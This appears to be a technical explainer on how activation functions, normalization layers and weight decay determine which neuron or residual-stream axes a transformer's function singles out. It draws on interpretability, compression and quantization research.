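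Koike-Akino (2026), in *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes*, writes the resulting SwiGLU symmetries using a permutation P and a diagonal matrix D. W_gate becomes PW_gate, W_up becomes DPW_up, and W_down becomes W_down P⁻¹D⁻¹. Koike-Akino applied these rewritings, and similar ones for attention, to SmolLM2-135M to search for a version that compresses to a smaller file. The scale factors were powers of two, which computers can normally multiply by without rounding. The best version's compressed file was about 14 kilobytes smaller, and the model had exactly zero error on the sampled outputs.

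An MLP layer in Llama-3.2-1B has 8,192 neurons, so it has 8,192 continuous rescalings and as many sign flips. A GELU layer of the same width has no continuous symmetries of this kind. These extra symmetries do not make the axes any less special. In the last section, the axes could be recovered from ReLU's symmetry group but not from GELU's, because the proof relies on rescalings. SwiGLU's group contains rescalings, so the axes can be recovered from it too. Some recent optimizers take these symmetries into account. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (Lau and Su, 2026) starts from the permutations, and *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (Shirodkar, 2026) includes the rescalings.

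### The sign of an activation is a convention

Reversing the signs of a SwiGLU neuron's up row and down column leaves the model's output unchanged but negates the neuron's activation, so the inputs that produced its highest values now produce its lowest. A claim such as "this neuron activates positively on questions" is therefore meaningful only if we first choose a convention for the signs of the up and down weights.

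Weight decay doesn't determine the signs, because it depends only on the sizes of the weights. The signs in a trained model depend on its random initial weights.

This problem has simple workarounds. One is to multiply the neuron's value by its down column, which gives the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream and does not depend on the convention. Another is to flip every neuron whose gate and up rows point in roughly opposite directions. This applies the same rule to all neurons, but the rule is fragile when the two rows are nearly orthogonal. Either way, it makes sense to look at both ends of a neuron's range.

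The scale of a SwiGLU neuron's value is arbitrary, and some measures of the neuron's importance depend on it. Multiplying an up row by c and dividing the matching down column by c leaves the function unchanged, but it divides the up row's gradient by c and multiplies the down column's gradient by c. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves that if all these gradients are nonzero, such rescaling can put the neurons' combined gradient norms in any order. A ranking of neurons by raw gradient norm therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. Rescaling doesn't change the product of a weight and its gradient, because the factors of c cancel.

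The function a SwiGLU neuron computes determines the gate row's length and sign, and the line along which the up row points. So a description of the neuron needs two reading directions and one writing direction. The gate value mostly determines whether the neuron contributes much, while the up value sets the sign and scales the amount. A label based only on the inputs where the neuron's value is largest may not show whether the gate or the up value made it large.

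### Bilinear layers

Every SwiGLU layer contains a simpler layer in which the gate and up rows play equal parts. SiLU satisfies SiLU(z) − SiLU(−z) = z, and Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, use this identity to split the output into two parts. The average of the outputs at x and −x is exactly half the output of the bilinear layer with the same weights,

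W_down(W_gate x ⊙ W_up x).

In the example, the neuron contributes −4.39 at (1, 2) and −1.61 at (−1, −2). Their average is −3, half the −6 in the bilinear column. GELU and ReLU satisfy the same identity, so GeGLU and ReGLU layers with these weights would have the same average.

People also train models with bilinear layers. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) found that language models with bilinear layers reached the same loss as those with SwiGLU when trained for the same amount of time, and a slightly higher loss when trained on the same amount of data.

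A bilinear layer with a single output has as much continuous freedom as a linear one. If we absorb the down weights into the up rows, the output is xᵀW_gateᵀW_up x. Only the product W_gateᵀW_up matters, so we can replace W_gate with AW_gate and W_up with (Aᵀ)⁻¹W_up for any invertible A, just as with an attention head's queries and keys. Suppose there are two neurons, W_gate and W_up are both the identity, and both down weights are 1. On the input (1, 2), the neurons have values 1 and 4, and the output is 5. If we change the gate rows to (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the up rows to (1, 0) and (−1, 1), the neurons' values become 3 and 2. The output is still 5, and it is unchanged for every other input too. This change is a shear, whereas the squared neurons in the last section allowed only rotations.

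A second output usually removes this freedom. If it weights the two neurons by 2 and 1, the change raises its value from 6 to 8. So we need to know how many neurons a layer with many outputs can have before this freedom returns.

### When the neurons are unique

The weights of a bilinear layer form a third-order tensor, an array with three indices:

T_kij = sum over neurons n of (W_down)_kn (W_gate)_ni (W_up)_nj.

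Output k is the sum of T_kij x_i x_j over all i and j. Each neuron contributes an outer product of three vectors to T, and if T can be split into such terms in only one way, T determines the neurons. Third-order tensors often have a unique splitting of this kind, but a matrix has one only if its rank is 1, which is why the single-output case left so much freedom.

The classic condition is Kruskal's theorem. The Kruskal rank of a list of vectors is the largest k such that every choice of k vectors from the list is linearly independent. As *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (2026) states the theorem, a sum of r outer products is unique, up to reordering and rescaling, if

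2r ≤ k_a + k_b + k_c − 2,

where k_a, k_b and k_c are the Kruskal ranks of the three lists. The condition holds if each list is linearly independent, the case that *A homogeneous geometry of low-rank tensors* (2025) singles out as a corollary. It can also hold with somewhat more terms than dimensions, up to 1.5d − 1 terms in d dimensions according to *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020). It is sufficient but not necessary, as *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) points out, so a decomposition that fails it may still be unique.

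The theorem does not quite apply to a bilinear layer's function. The gate and up rows act on the same input, so x_i x_j equals x_j x_i, and the function determines only the sums T_kij + T_kji. A neuron with gate row g and up row u therefore contributes its down column times the symmetric matrix ½(guᵀ + ugᵀ), which has rank 2 unless g and u are parallel. We need a uniqueness theorem for sums of terms that are each a vector times a rank-2 matrix.

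Domanov and De Lathauwer (2018), in *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor*, collect several. For a bilinear layer with m neurons, two of them reduce to the following conditions, either of which is enough:

- All 2m gate and up rows are linearly independent, and no two down columns are parallel. This requires at least twice as many input dimensions as neurons.
- The down columns are linearly independent, no neuron's gate and up rows are parallel, and the gate and up rows of any m/2 + 1 neurons are linearly independent. With random weights and d input and output dimensions (d even), this works for up to d − 2 neurons.

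Each neuron's symmetric matrix then determines its gate and up rows, except for their scale and order, because a product of two linear expressions factors in only one way. The remaining symmetries are permuting the neurons, rescaling a neuron's three vectors, and swapping its gate and up rows.

Language models have wider layers than this. Llama-3.2-1B has 8,192 neurons per MLP layer and 2,048 residual-stream coordinates, so a bilinear layer of the same shape would meet neither condition. It would still have far fewer neurons than the number at which uniqueness has to fail. Yang (2013), in *On partial and generic uniqueness of block term tensor decompositions*, notes that there are infinitely many decompositions once the terms have more free parameters than the tensor has entries. Here the symmetric tensor would have about 4.3 billion independent entries and each neuron would have 6,142 parameters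 (3 × 2,048, minus two for rescaling), so uniqueness has to fail above around 700,000 neurons. The neurons of such a layer are probably unique for typical weights, but these theorems don't prove it.

An activation function on the gate makes the neurons easier to separate. In a ReGLU layer, the output has a crease wherever a gate value crosses zero, and each crease reveals the line of one gate row, however many neurons there are (provided no two creases coincide). SiLU has no creases, but Shi and Fu's formula for the second derivatives has a similar asymmetry. For one neuron and one output, the matrix of second derivatives is the down weight times

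σ″(g·x)(u·x)ggᵀ + σ′(g·x)(guᵀ + ugᵀ).

The first term contains the gate row on its own, and the up row has no matching term. In a bilinear layer, σ″ is zero, so the first term disappears and the two rows become interchangeable.

### Reading a bilinear layer from its weights

Even if a bilinear layer's neurons are unique, they may not be the easiest directions to interpret. Pearce and colleagues analyzed such layers without using the neurons, developing a 2023 suggestion by Lee Sharkey that *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) had also followed up. They choose an output direction, such as the one that raises the score for the digit 5, and combine the tensor's slices into one symmetric matrix Q for it. The output in that direction is xᵀQx, and the eigenvectors v and eigenvalues λ of Q turn it into a sum of separate terms:

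λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

When the eigenvalues are all different, the function determines each eigenvector except for its sign, which squaring removes.

In image classifiers trained on handwritten digits, the leading eigenvectors looked like pen strokes or whole digits. Those for the digit 5 responded to its top stroke and its lower curve. Leading eigenvectors from separate training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. Models trained without added noise had eigenvectors that focused on a few outlying pixels, and Pearce and colleagues used this to construct misleading inputs directly from the weights.

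In a six-layer language model trained on children's stories, they studied an output feature that turns negative sentiment into positive after words like "not". (The input and output features came from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split activations into many rarely active parts.) The matrix for this feature had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. That is what one would expect from a product of two unrelated quantities, since

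ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)².

If a is negation and b is negative sentiment, the two squares are equal and cancel when only a or only b is present, but the positive square is larger when both are. An approximation using these two eigenvectors correlated at 0.66 with the feature's actual value, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example, but for most output features in the three language models they tested, two eigenvectors gave correlations above 0.75 on inputs where the feature was active.

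The eigenvectors differ for each output direction, so they do not give the hidden layer a single set of axes, and a deep model first needs another method to find meaningful output directions. They also have to be orthogonal, which the concepts a network uses need not be. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports a related result for autoencoders with bilinear units, which recovered a stable subspace even though the individual units were not stable. In that case, interpreting the subspace looks better than interpreting any axis within it.

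The tensor can also help compare models. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) compares bilinear transformers through their weight tensors, which permuting or rescaling neurons leaves unchanged. This approach does not work for a whole SwiGLU layer. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains that no such tensor represents a layer whose gate has a nonlinear activation. A tensor of this kind would describe only the part of the output that is the same at x and −x.

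### Sorting gated neurons by their angles

In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) classified every MLP neuron in 12 trained models by the cosines between its gate row, up row and down column. The models have roughly 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Those from the Gemma family use GeGLU, and those from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families use SwiGLU.

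The classification accounts for the sign ambiguity. Flipping the signs of the up row and down column together doesn't change the cosine between them, so the classification uses that cosine with its sign. The flip does change the sign of the cosine between the gate row and the down column, so the classification uses only its absolute value. Gerstner and Schütze treated cosines between −0.5 and 0.5 as close to zero, which gives six classes.

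| Class | Up row and down column | Gate row and down column | Typical effect when the gate is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Similar | Same line | Adds more of the direction it detects |
| Depletion | Opposite | Same line | Removes the direction it detects |
| Conditional enrichment | Similar | Near orthogonal | Strengthens the up direction if the gate direction is present |
| Conditional depletion | Opposite | Near orthogonal | Weakens the up direction if the gate direction is present |
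| Proportional change | Near orthogonal | Same line | Adds or subtracts the gate direction, depending on the up value |
| Orthogonal output | Near orthogonal | Near orthogonal | Writes a direction unlike either one it reads |

In Llama-3.2-3B, about 25% of neurons fell into the first five classes, so they wrote roughly along a direction they also read. The share reached 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons were in one class, conditional enrichment. In all 12 models, the median cosine between up row and down column was positive in the early and middle layers and negative at the end, so later layers tended to remove what they detected.

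These cosines are far too large to be chance, since random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have cosines of a few hundredths at most. But a positive median does not show that training treats the neuron axes differently from random ones. If we replaced the neurons with random mixtures, combining the up rows and the down columns in the same proportions, each mixture would have a cosine near the layer's average, and the spread between neurons would be lost. Gerstner and Schütze found a wide spread, with many outliers in almost every layer and separate clusters in some. This is better evidence that training treats the neuron axes differently, though they did not run the comparison with mixtures.

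The gate and up rows were close to orthogonal in most neurons. Such rows can still respond to the same concept, and Gerstner and Schütze found several neurons where they seemed to. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, are orthogonal, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). A neuron that reads both directions has a large positive value only when both are present, which is a stricter condition than reading one direction twice. In OLMo-7B, they describe a neuron whose gate and up rows both respond when "well" is a likely next word, and which then makes "well" more likely. Its highest value in their sample was on "Oh", just before "well".

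Another OLMo neuron can suppress or promote the word "again", depending on the sign of its value. Its down column points away from "again", so a positive value suppresses the word. When "again" is already a plausible continuation, the gate value is slightly negative, SiLU keeps it slightly negative, and the up value is positive, so the neuron's value is negative and makes "again" more likely. ReLU would set the negative gate value to zero, so the neuron would have no effect in these cases.

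Gerstner and Schütze chose their case studies from the last few layers and looked for neurons they expected to be interpretable, so we can't use the examples to estimate how often the three directions of a gated neuron correspond to recognizable concepts. The classes cover every neuron but depend only on the angles between these directions. A conditional enrichment neuron strengthens some direction in the residual stream whether or not that direction corresponds to anything a person would recognize.

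## LayerNorm, RMSNorm and other normalization layers

An MLP layer adds its neurons' output to the residual stream, where no activation function acts on the coordinates. But most transformers normalize the stream before the next layer reads it, rescaling each token's vector to a standard size, which helps keep training stable. The two usual methods are LayerNorm, used in the GPT-3 models, and RMSNorm, used in the Llama and Qwen models. In both methods, some steps preserve the stream's rotation symmetry and others break it.

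### Four steps

LayerNorm applies four operations to a vector x with d coordinates. It subtracts the mean of the coordinates from each of them, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate j by its own gain γⱼ, and adds a bias βⱼ. RMSNorm usually has only the two middle steps, and it divides by the root mean square,

RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d).

After LayerNorm subtracts the mean, the standard deviation equals the root mean square, so LayerNorm's second step is the same division that RMSNorm performs.

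The table shows three of the steps applied to x = (1, 2, 6), with two rotations. The first is the 53-degree rotation from earlier, applied to the first two coordinates. The second is a 60-degree rotation around the direction (1, 1, 1). Its matrix has rows (2/3, −1/3, 2/3), (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), so it mixes all three coordinates.

| Step | Rotation | Step, then rotation | Rotation, then step |
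|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the root mean square | 53° | (−0.27, 0.54, 1.62) | (−0.27, 0.54, 1.62) |
| Divide by the root mean square | 60° around (1, 1, 1) | (1.08, 0, 1.35) | (1.08, 0, 1.35) |
| Subtract the mean | 53° | (−0.4, −2.2, 3) | (−3.33, −0.33, 3.67) |
| Subtract the mean | 60° around (1, 1, 1) | (1, −3, 2) | (1, −3, 2) |
| Multiply by gains (2, 1, 1) | 53° | (−0.4, 2.8, 6) | (−2, 2, 6) |
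| Multiply by gains (2, 1, 1) | 60° around (1, 1, 1) | (4.67, 0.67, 4.67) | (8, 0, 5) |

Dividing a vector by its root mean square commutes with every rotation, because the root mean square depends only on the vector's length. Implementations add a small constant ε under the square root to avoid dividing by zero, and *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) points out that the division still commutes with rotations. The division also cancels any rescaling of the vector by a positive number, as *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) showed, though ε makes this cancellation slightly inexact.

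General invertible maps do not commute with RMSNorm, because they stretch some vectors more than others. *DOTResize* (2025), a method for merging coordinates, therefore factors its invertible map into a rotation, applied before RMSNorm, and a triangular matrix, applied after it.

LayerNorm's first step, subtracting the mean, removes the part of x that lies along (1, 1, 1). A rotation commutes with this step only if it maps that direction to itself or to its opposite, which is why the 60-degree rotation commutes and the 53-degree one does not. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) identifies the remaining symmetries as the rotations of the (d − 1)-dimensional space perpendicular to (1, …, 1). The step therefore singles out one direction but no set of axes. In a stream with 4,096 coordinates, rotations have about 8.4 million continuous degrees of freedom, and subtracting the mean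 removes only 4,095 of them.

The gain is the only step that singles out the coordinate axes. It commutes with a rotation only if the rotation never mixes coordinates with different gains. The bias β does not restrict the rotation, because we can rotate β too.

### Folding the gain into the next matrix

In most current models, the normalized vector goes only to weight matrices. If n is the vector before the gain and W is the next matrix, then

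W(γ ⊙ n) = (W diag(γ))n.

We can multiply column j of the next layer's weight matrix W by γⱼ and set the gain to 1 without changing the function. With gains (2, 1, 1), for example, a row (3, 5, 1) of W becomes (6, 5, 1). If the normalization layer has a bias β, Wβ is added to the next layer's bias, using the original W. Once the gain is 1, RMSNorm commutes with every rotation.

The symmetry exists even if we leave the gain in the normalization layer. For a rotation R of the stream, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* replaces W with W diag(γ)Rᵀdiag(γ)⁻¹, which works as long as no gain is zero. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) also allows the rotated model to have new gains, which someone might use to disguise a copied model. An attempt to detect such copies by finding the best rotation between two models' weights failed because the same procedure also aligned unrelated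 models.

Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, considers a narrower set of symmetries, in which each gain stays attached to one coordinate and the next matrix is changed only by the rotation applied to the residual stream. If no two coordinates have the same gains in every normalization step, the only such rotations are permutations and sign flips. Sweeney checked five trained models from the Llama, SmolLM2 and TinyLlama families. Up to 345 coordinates shared a gain with another coordinate within a single step, but no two coordinates had the same gains in every step. The restriction to permutations and sign flips comes from keeping the gains attached to coordinates, since the function of an RMSNorm model does not single out any coordinate of its residual stream.

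Even the narrower symmetries affect claims about individual coordinates, because coordinate 17 in one model can be minus coordinate 203 in another that computes the same function. Sweeney moved a small fine-tuning update for classifying sentence sentiment to a relabeled copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Accuracy was 94.4% when Sweeney reordered the update's coordinates and flipped their signs to match the copy, but 52.3% with the reordering alone.

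LayerNorm does not allow the signs of coordinates to be flipped separately, because flipping one changes the mean. When Sweeney flipped signs this way in GPT-2, the logits (the model's scores for possible next tokens) changed by as much as 105.8. In seven other models, permitted relabelings changed the logits by at most about 0.0001.

### Turning LayerNorm into RMSNorm

A LayerNorm model becomes an RMSNorm model if we remove the mean from everything written to the residual stream. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) proves this for models that normalize before each layer. We subtract the mean from every embedding, from each column of every matrix that writes to the stream, and from the output biases of those layers. A layer that used to write (1, 2, 6) now writes (−2, −1, 3). The stream is a sum of these zero-mean vectors, so its mean is zero at every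 depth. LayerNorm's first step, subtracting the mean, then has no effect, and we can delete it.

Jiang and colleagues converted a large image classifier, ViT-H/14, without changing its accuracy. Rounding still causes tiny differences, but they observed that switching between software libraries' versions of LayerNorm could cause larger ones.

Every rotation of the residual stream is a symmetry of the converted model, including those that move (1, …, 1). That direction was special in the original model only because the component along it had no effect on later layers. In a LayerNorm model, we can add any multiple of (1, …, 1) to a layer's output without changing the function the model computes. For example, the vectors (1, 2, 6) and (101, 102, 106) are equivalent to every later layer. So we learn little from the raw value of a stream coordinate in such a model until we subtract the mean.

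Even the number of coordinates in the residual stream can change without altering the network's function. Jiang and colleagues drop one, since the last coordinate of a zero-mean vector follows from the others. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) instead maps the stream into a wider one, using a rectangular matrix with orthonormal columns.

LayerNorm's missing dimension can be detected from a model's logits alone. Subtracting one logit vector from another cancels the final bias, and the differences span one dimension fewer than they would with RMSNorm. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* used this to tell the two methods apart in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models. The test also gave the expected answer for ada and babbage, two OpenAI models that the researchers could query only through an API.

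### Rotating trained models to compress them

Engineers now routinely rotate trained language models because some bases are easier to compress than others. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove that any rotation of the residual stream preserves an RMSNorm model's function, and they convert LayerNorm models to RMSNorm first. They rotate the stream onto its principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the stream varies along them, and delete those with the least variation. Because the best directions differ from layer to layer, they use a separate rotation for each block and add a matrix to the residual connection to convert between bases.

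The rotation leaves the model's output unchanged, but the deletion makes its predictions worse. Slicing LLaMA-2 7B by 25% raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 5.47 to 7.24. Removing the columns or rows with the smallest norms in the original basis raised perplexity into the thousands after just a few deletions, so the original coordinates are evidently poor units to delete.

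Quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits, benefits from rotation for another reason. A 4-bit scheme might divide a vector by a seventh of its largest value and round each coordinate to the nearest integer. For (28, 1, 1, 1), the step size is 4 and all three ones round to zero, an error of length 1.73. One rotation turns the vector into (15.5, 13.5, 13.5, 13.5), which reduces the step size to 2.2 and the length of the error to 0.37.

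*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) applies this to whole models. It folds the gains into the next matrices, then rotates the stream with a randomized Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same absolute value. With every number kept at high precision, the rotated LLaMA-2 models had perplexities of 5.47, 4.88 and 3.32 at the three model sizes, equal to the unrotated models to two decimal places. When weights, activations and stored keys and values were all in 4 bits, the 7B model's perplexity was 6.10 with the Hadamard rotation and 7.45 with a uniformly random one.

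The choice of rotation can affect accuracy after rounding. In *SpinQuant*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried 100 random rotations of LLaMA-2 7B in 4 bits, and the best beat the worst by 13 percentage points in average accuracy on reasoning tasks. All 100 models computed the same function before rounding. Rounding acts on each coordinate separately, as an activation function does, so it breaks a symmetry that the original model had. Liu and colleagues then trained the rotation while keeping the weights fixed. *ConQuR* (2026) still folds the gain first and then absorbs its learned rotations into the surrounding matrices, and *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same invariance to shrink the residual stream.

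### How the gain ties training to the axes

Folding shows that a trained model can compute the same function without a separate gain. The gain can still affect how the model trains, because training adjusts a separate gain parameter for each coordinate.

Suppose one output of the next layer has weights m = (1, 2) on two stream coordinates, and both gains have their usual starting value of 1. The layer's effective weight on coordinate j is γⱼmⱼ. Let dⱼ be the derivative of the loss with respect to that effective weight. Then the gradient is γⱼdⱼ for mⱼ and mⱼdⱼ for γⱼ. After a small step of gradient descent with learning rate η, the effective weight has changed by about

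−η(γⱼ² + mⱼ²)dⱼ.

The bracket is 2 for the first coordinate and 5 for the second, so the gain gives each coordinate its own learning rate. These rates depend on the choice of axes. If d = (1, 1), the step is proportional to (2, 5). In a copy of the model rotated by 53 degrees, m is (−1, 2) and d is (−0.2, 1.4), so the step is proportional to (−0.4, 7), whereas rotating the original step gives (−2.8, 4.6). The two copies therefore compute different functions after one step of plain gradient descent, even though they computed the same function before it.

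Freezing the gains at 1 removes the difference, since the steps are then d and its rotated version. A single gain shared by all coordinates also removes it, because the original step is then proportional to (4, 7) and the rotated copy's step is proportional to (−3.2, 7.4), which is (4, 7) rotated by 53 degrees. Elhage and colleagues used this kind of gain in their modified model, which performed as well as their LayerNorm baseline.

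Jiang and colleagues faced a similar problem when they used their conversion during training, because two networks that compute the same function can differ in how fast and how stably they train. The researchers therefore computed with the RMSNorm version but applied the updates to the original LayerNorm weights.

The gain probably has only a modest effect in a real layer. When coordinate j feeds many outputs, its gain can only lengthen or shorten column j of the next matrix, while the rest of the update rotates normally. Outlier coordinates can also appear without a trainable gain, as He, Noci and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*.

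If training gave each coordinate of the residual stream a stable role, separately trained models might share the same roles. Sweeney looked for matches between models by reordering coordinates and flipping signs. Models fine-tuned from the same base had kept 96% to 100% of their coordinates in place. Between separate pretraining runs, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, a match of the whole stream failed on new text, and only 0.5% to 3.1% of coordinates had stable partners. Two generations of a model differ in more than their random seeds, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the seed. Still, it gives little support to the idea that most coordinates would have the same role if a model were trained again.

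### Normalizing after the residual addition

*How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) contrasts two transformer designs that normalize in different places. If f is an attention or MLP layer, the original "post-norm" design computes norm(x + f(x)), and the newer "pre-norm" design computes x + f(norm(x)). BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, uses post-norm.

In a post-norm model, the output of the gain is the residual stream. The next layer's input matrix could absorb the gain, but the stream also goes directly to the next addition without passing through a matrix. So we cannot fold the gain into a matrix, and the function the model computes can depend on the axes.

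Dividing by the root mean square puts every vector on a sphere, and the gain then stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid aligned with the coordinate axes. A rotation would tilt the ellipsoid, and no choice of gains can produce a tilted one. If all the gains differ in size, an RMSNorm model of this kind keeps only permutations and sign flips of the stream. The same restriction applies to a pre-norm model that also normalizes a layer's output, gain included, just before adding it to the stream.

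Converting LayerNorm to RMSNorm now also requires extra computation. The gain and bias can make the stream's mean nonzero again after every normalization, so Jiang and colleagues have to subtract the mean explicitly each time.

The gains give a researcher some reason to look at single coordinates of a post-norm stream, but a weaker reason than an activation function does. A gain multiplies its coordinate by a fixed factor and has no threshold at which the coordinate turns on. Also, if the gains are nearly equal, the rotated model is nearly equivalent to the original.

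### Normalizing queries and keys

Some models also normalize each head's queries and keys before taking their dot products. He and colleagues use this to prevent a training failure in which large dot products make each token attend to a single position.

In an attention head without rotary encoding, the queries can be multiplied by any invertible matrix, and the keys by its inverse transpose, without changing the attention scores. Dividing each query and key by its root mean square restricts this matrix to a rotation shared by both, although W_Q and W_K can each still be rescaled as a whole. For a head with 128 coordinates, this reduces the symmetry from 16,384 dimensions to 8,128, plus two for the rescalings.

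A per-coordinate gain removes the rotations too. If γ and δ are the gains for queries and keys, and q and k are the normalized vectors, the score is

γ₁δ₁q₁k₁ + γ₂δ₂q₂k₂ + …

This sum multiplies queries and keys directly, with no weight matrix in between to absorb the gains. If the products γⱼδⱼ all differ in size, the only remaining symmetries are permutations and sign flips. Rotary encoding restricts the symmetries further. With normalization but no gains, it leaves one free rotation angle for each of the 64 pairs of coordinates, and gains that differ within a pair remove that freedom.

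In a model with such gains, the function therefore privileges individual query coordinates, which were arbitrary in the heads described earlier. Each coordinate contributes its own weighted term to the attention score, so we can ask what that term responds to. The coordinates of the head's value vectors remain arbitrary. In QuaRot, Ashkboos and colleagues build their rotation of the values into the weight matrices. Rotary encoding prevents this for queries and keys, so QuaRot rotates them while the model runs.

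### BatchNorm

BatchNorm, common in convolutional networks for images, normalizes each coordinate across a batch of training examples, whereas LayerNorm and RMSNorm normalize across the coordinates of a single vector. For each coordinate, BatchNorm subtracts the batch mean, divides by the batch standard deviation, and then applies a gain and a bias.

BatchNorm divides each coordinate by its standard deviation over the batch. If we multiply a coordinate's incoming weights by a positive constant, this division cancels the constant, so the outgoing weights don't need to change. Even a GELU neuron, which has no rescaling symmetry of its own, gains this one when BatchNorm comes before the activation function.

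BatchNorm does not commute with rotations. Suppose two coordinates each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5, so BatchNorm (with its gains at 1) leaves them unchanged. The variance is 1.5 along one diagonal and 0.5 along the other. If we first rotate by 45 degrees, the diagonals become the new axes, and BatchNorm rescales both variances to 1. This shrinks the point (1, 1) from length 1.41 to 1.15. The next layer's weights could correct this for one batch, but the scaling factors change from batch to batch.

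After training, BatchNorm normally uses fixed averages instead of batch statistics. It then multiplies each coordinate by one constant and adds another, and Jiang and colleagues note that engineers often merge these operations into the preceding convolution. So BatchNorm makes the axes special during training, but in the finished network only the activation function after it does. If a network had BatchNorm between its layers but no activation functions, its finished function could be written equally well in any other basis, even though training had treated the neurons' axes as special.

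Someone studying a channel in an image network can reasonably start with its axis, because a ReLU usually follows. BatchNorm's gain and bias set the typical size of the channel's values, so large incoming weights are not a sign that the channel matters more.

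## Weight decay and sparsity penalties

Most large models are trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Under plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding λ/2 times the sum of squared weights to the loss. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt et al., 2026) describes λ = 0.1 as a kind of default for language models.

The table compares this penalty with three other measures of the weights, using the temperature and humidity network.

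| Measure | Original network | Rotated by 53° | First neuron rescaled by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares (L2) | 7 | 7 | 18.25 |
| Sum of absolute values (L1) | 5 | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| Number of nonzero weights (L0) | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Largest absolute weight | 2 | 2.2 | 4 |

Only the sum of squares is unchanged by the rotation. It adds up the squared lengths of the columns of W₁ and the rows of W₂, which are all vectors in the hidden layer. A map A preserves these lengths for all weights only if it is a rotation (including reflections). Weight decay therefore reduces the symmetries of a linear layer from all invertible maps to rotations, and it doesn't favor any set of axes.

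### Low rank in no particular basis

Many pairs of matrices have the same product M = W₂W₁, and we can work out which pair has the smallest penalty. The answer depends on the singular values of M, the factors by which M stretches a certain set of perpendicular directions. Write M = USVᵀ, where S is diagonal and holds the singular values, and U and V have perpendicular unit columns. If ‖W‖² is the sum of squared entries of W, then

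sum of singular values = trace(UᵀW₂W₁V) ≤ ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖ ≤ ½(‖W₂‖² + ‖W₁‖²).

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second holds because (‖W₂‖ − ‖W₁‖)² cannot be negative. Both become equalities if

W₂ = U√S Qᵀ and W₁ = Q√S Vᵀ,

where Q is any matrix with perpendicular unit columns. So the smallest possible value of half the sum of squares is the sum of the singular values, known as the nuclear norm of M. The free choice of Q means that the minimum is the same in every rotated basis.

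In the temperature and humidity network, M is (2, 1). Its only singular value is √5, so the lowest possible weight decay penalty is about 2.24, compared with 3.5 for the original weights. An equivalent network with the lowest penalty keeps only the combination 2 × temperature + humidity in its hidden layer. It can store that combination in the first neuron, the second, or any mixture of the two, with the same penalty.

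The nuclear norm favors low rank because it penalizes singular values in proportion to their size. A matrix with singular values 3 and 4 has the same sum of squared entries as one with singular values 5 and 0, but their nuclear norms are 7 and 5. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) derives the effect for a two-layer linear network with squared error and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. Weight decay subtracts λ from each singular value of the best unpenalized solution and sets those smaller than λ to zero. With λ = 0.4, singular values of 1, 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.6, 0.2 and 0. If the network had a single weight matrix instead of a product, the same weight decay would divide all three by 1.4 and leave the rank unchanged.

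Their general theorem does not require a linear network or any particular loss. If two matrices enter a model only through their product, each local minimum of the loss with the squared penalty corresponds to a local minimum with the nuclear norm penalty, subject to the limit on the product's rank. This applies to the value-output product of an attention head and, in models without rotary encoding, to the query-key product.

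### Evidence from attention heads

To test this, Kobayashi and colleagues trained language models with 125 million parameters and varied the decay on the attention weights while holding it fixed elsewhere. They measured rank as the share of singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum. More decay lowered the rank of both attention products, and a decay of 0.1 already lowered it noticeably compared with no decay. An image transformer showed the same pattern.

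The reduction in rank isn't obviously useful. With decay on the MLP weights fixed at 0.1, test perplexity was 11.72 with no attention decay, 11.67 with 0.1 and 11.70 with 0.25. Raising the MLP decay from 0 to 0.25, with attention decay at 0.1, had a larger effect, reducing perplexity from 11.92 to 11.52.

Weight decay also varies in strength between models, since a coefficient of 0.1 is not always best. Han and colleagues found that values from 0.5 to 1.0 gave the lowest pretraining loss for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. For a one-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 did better than the larger values they tried.

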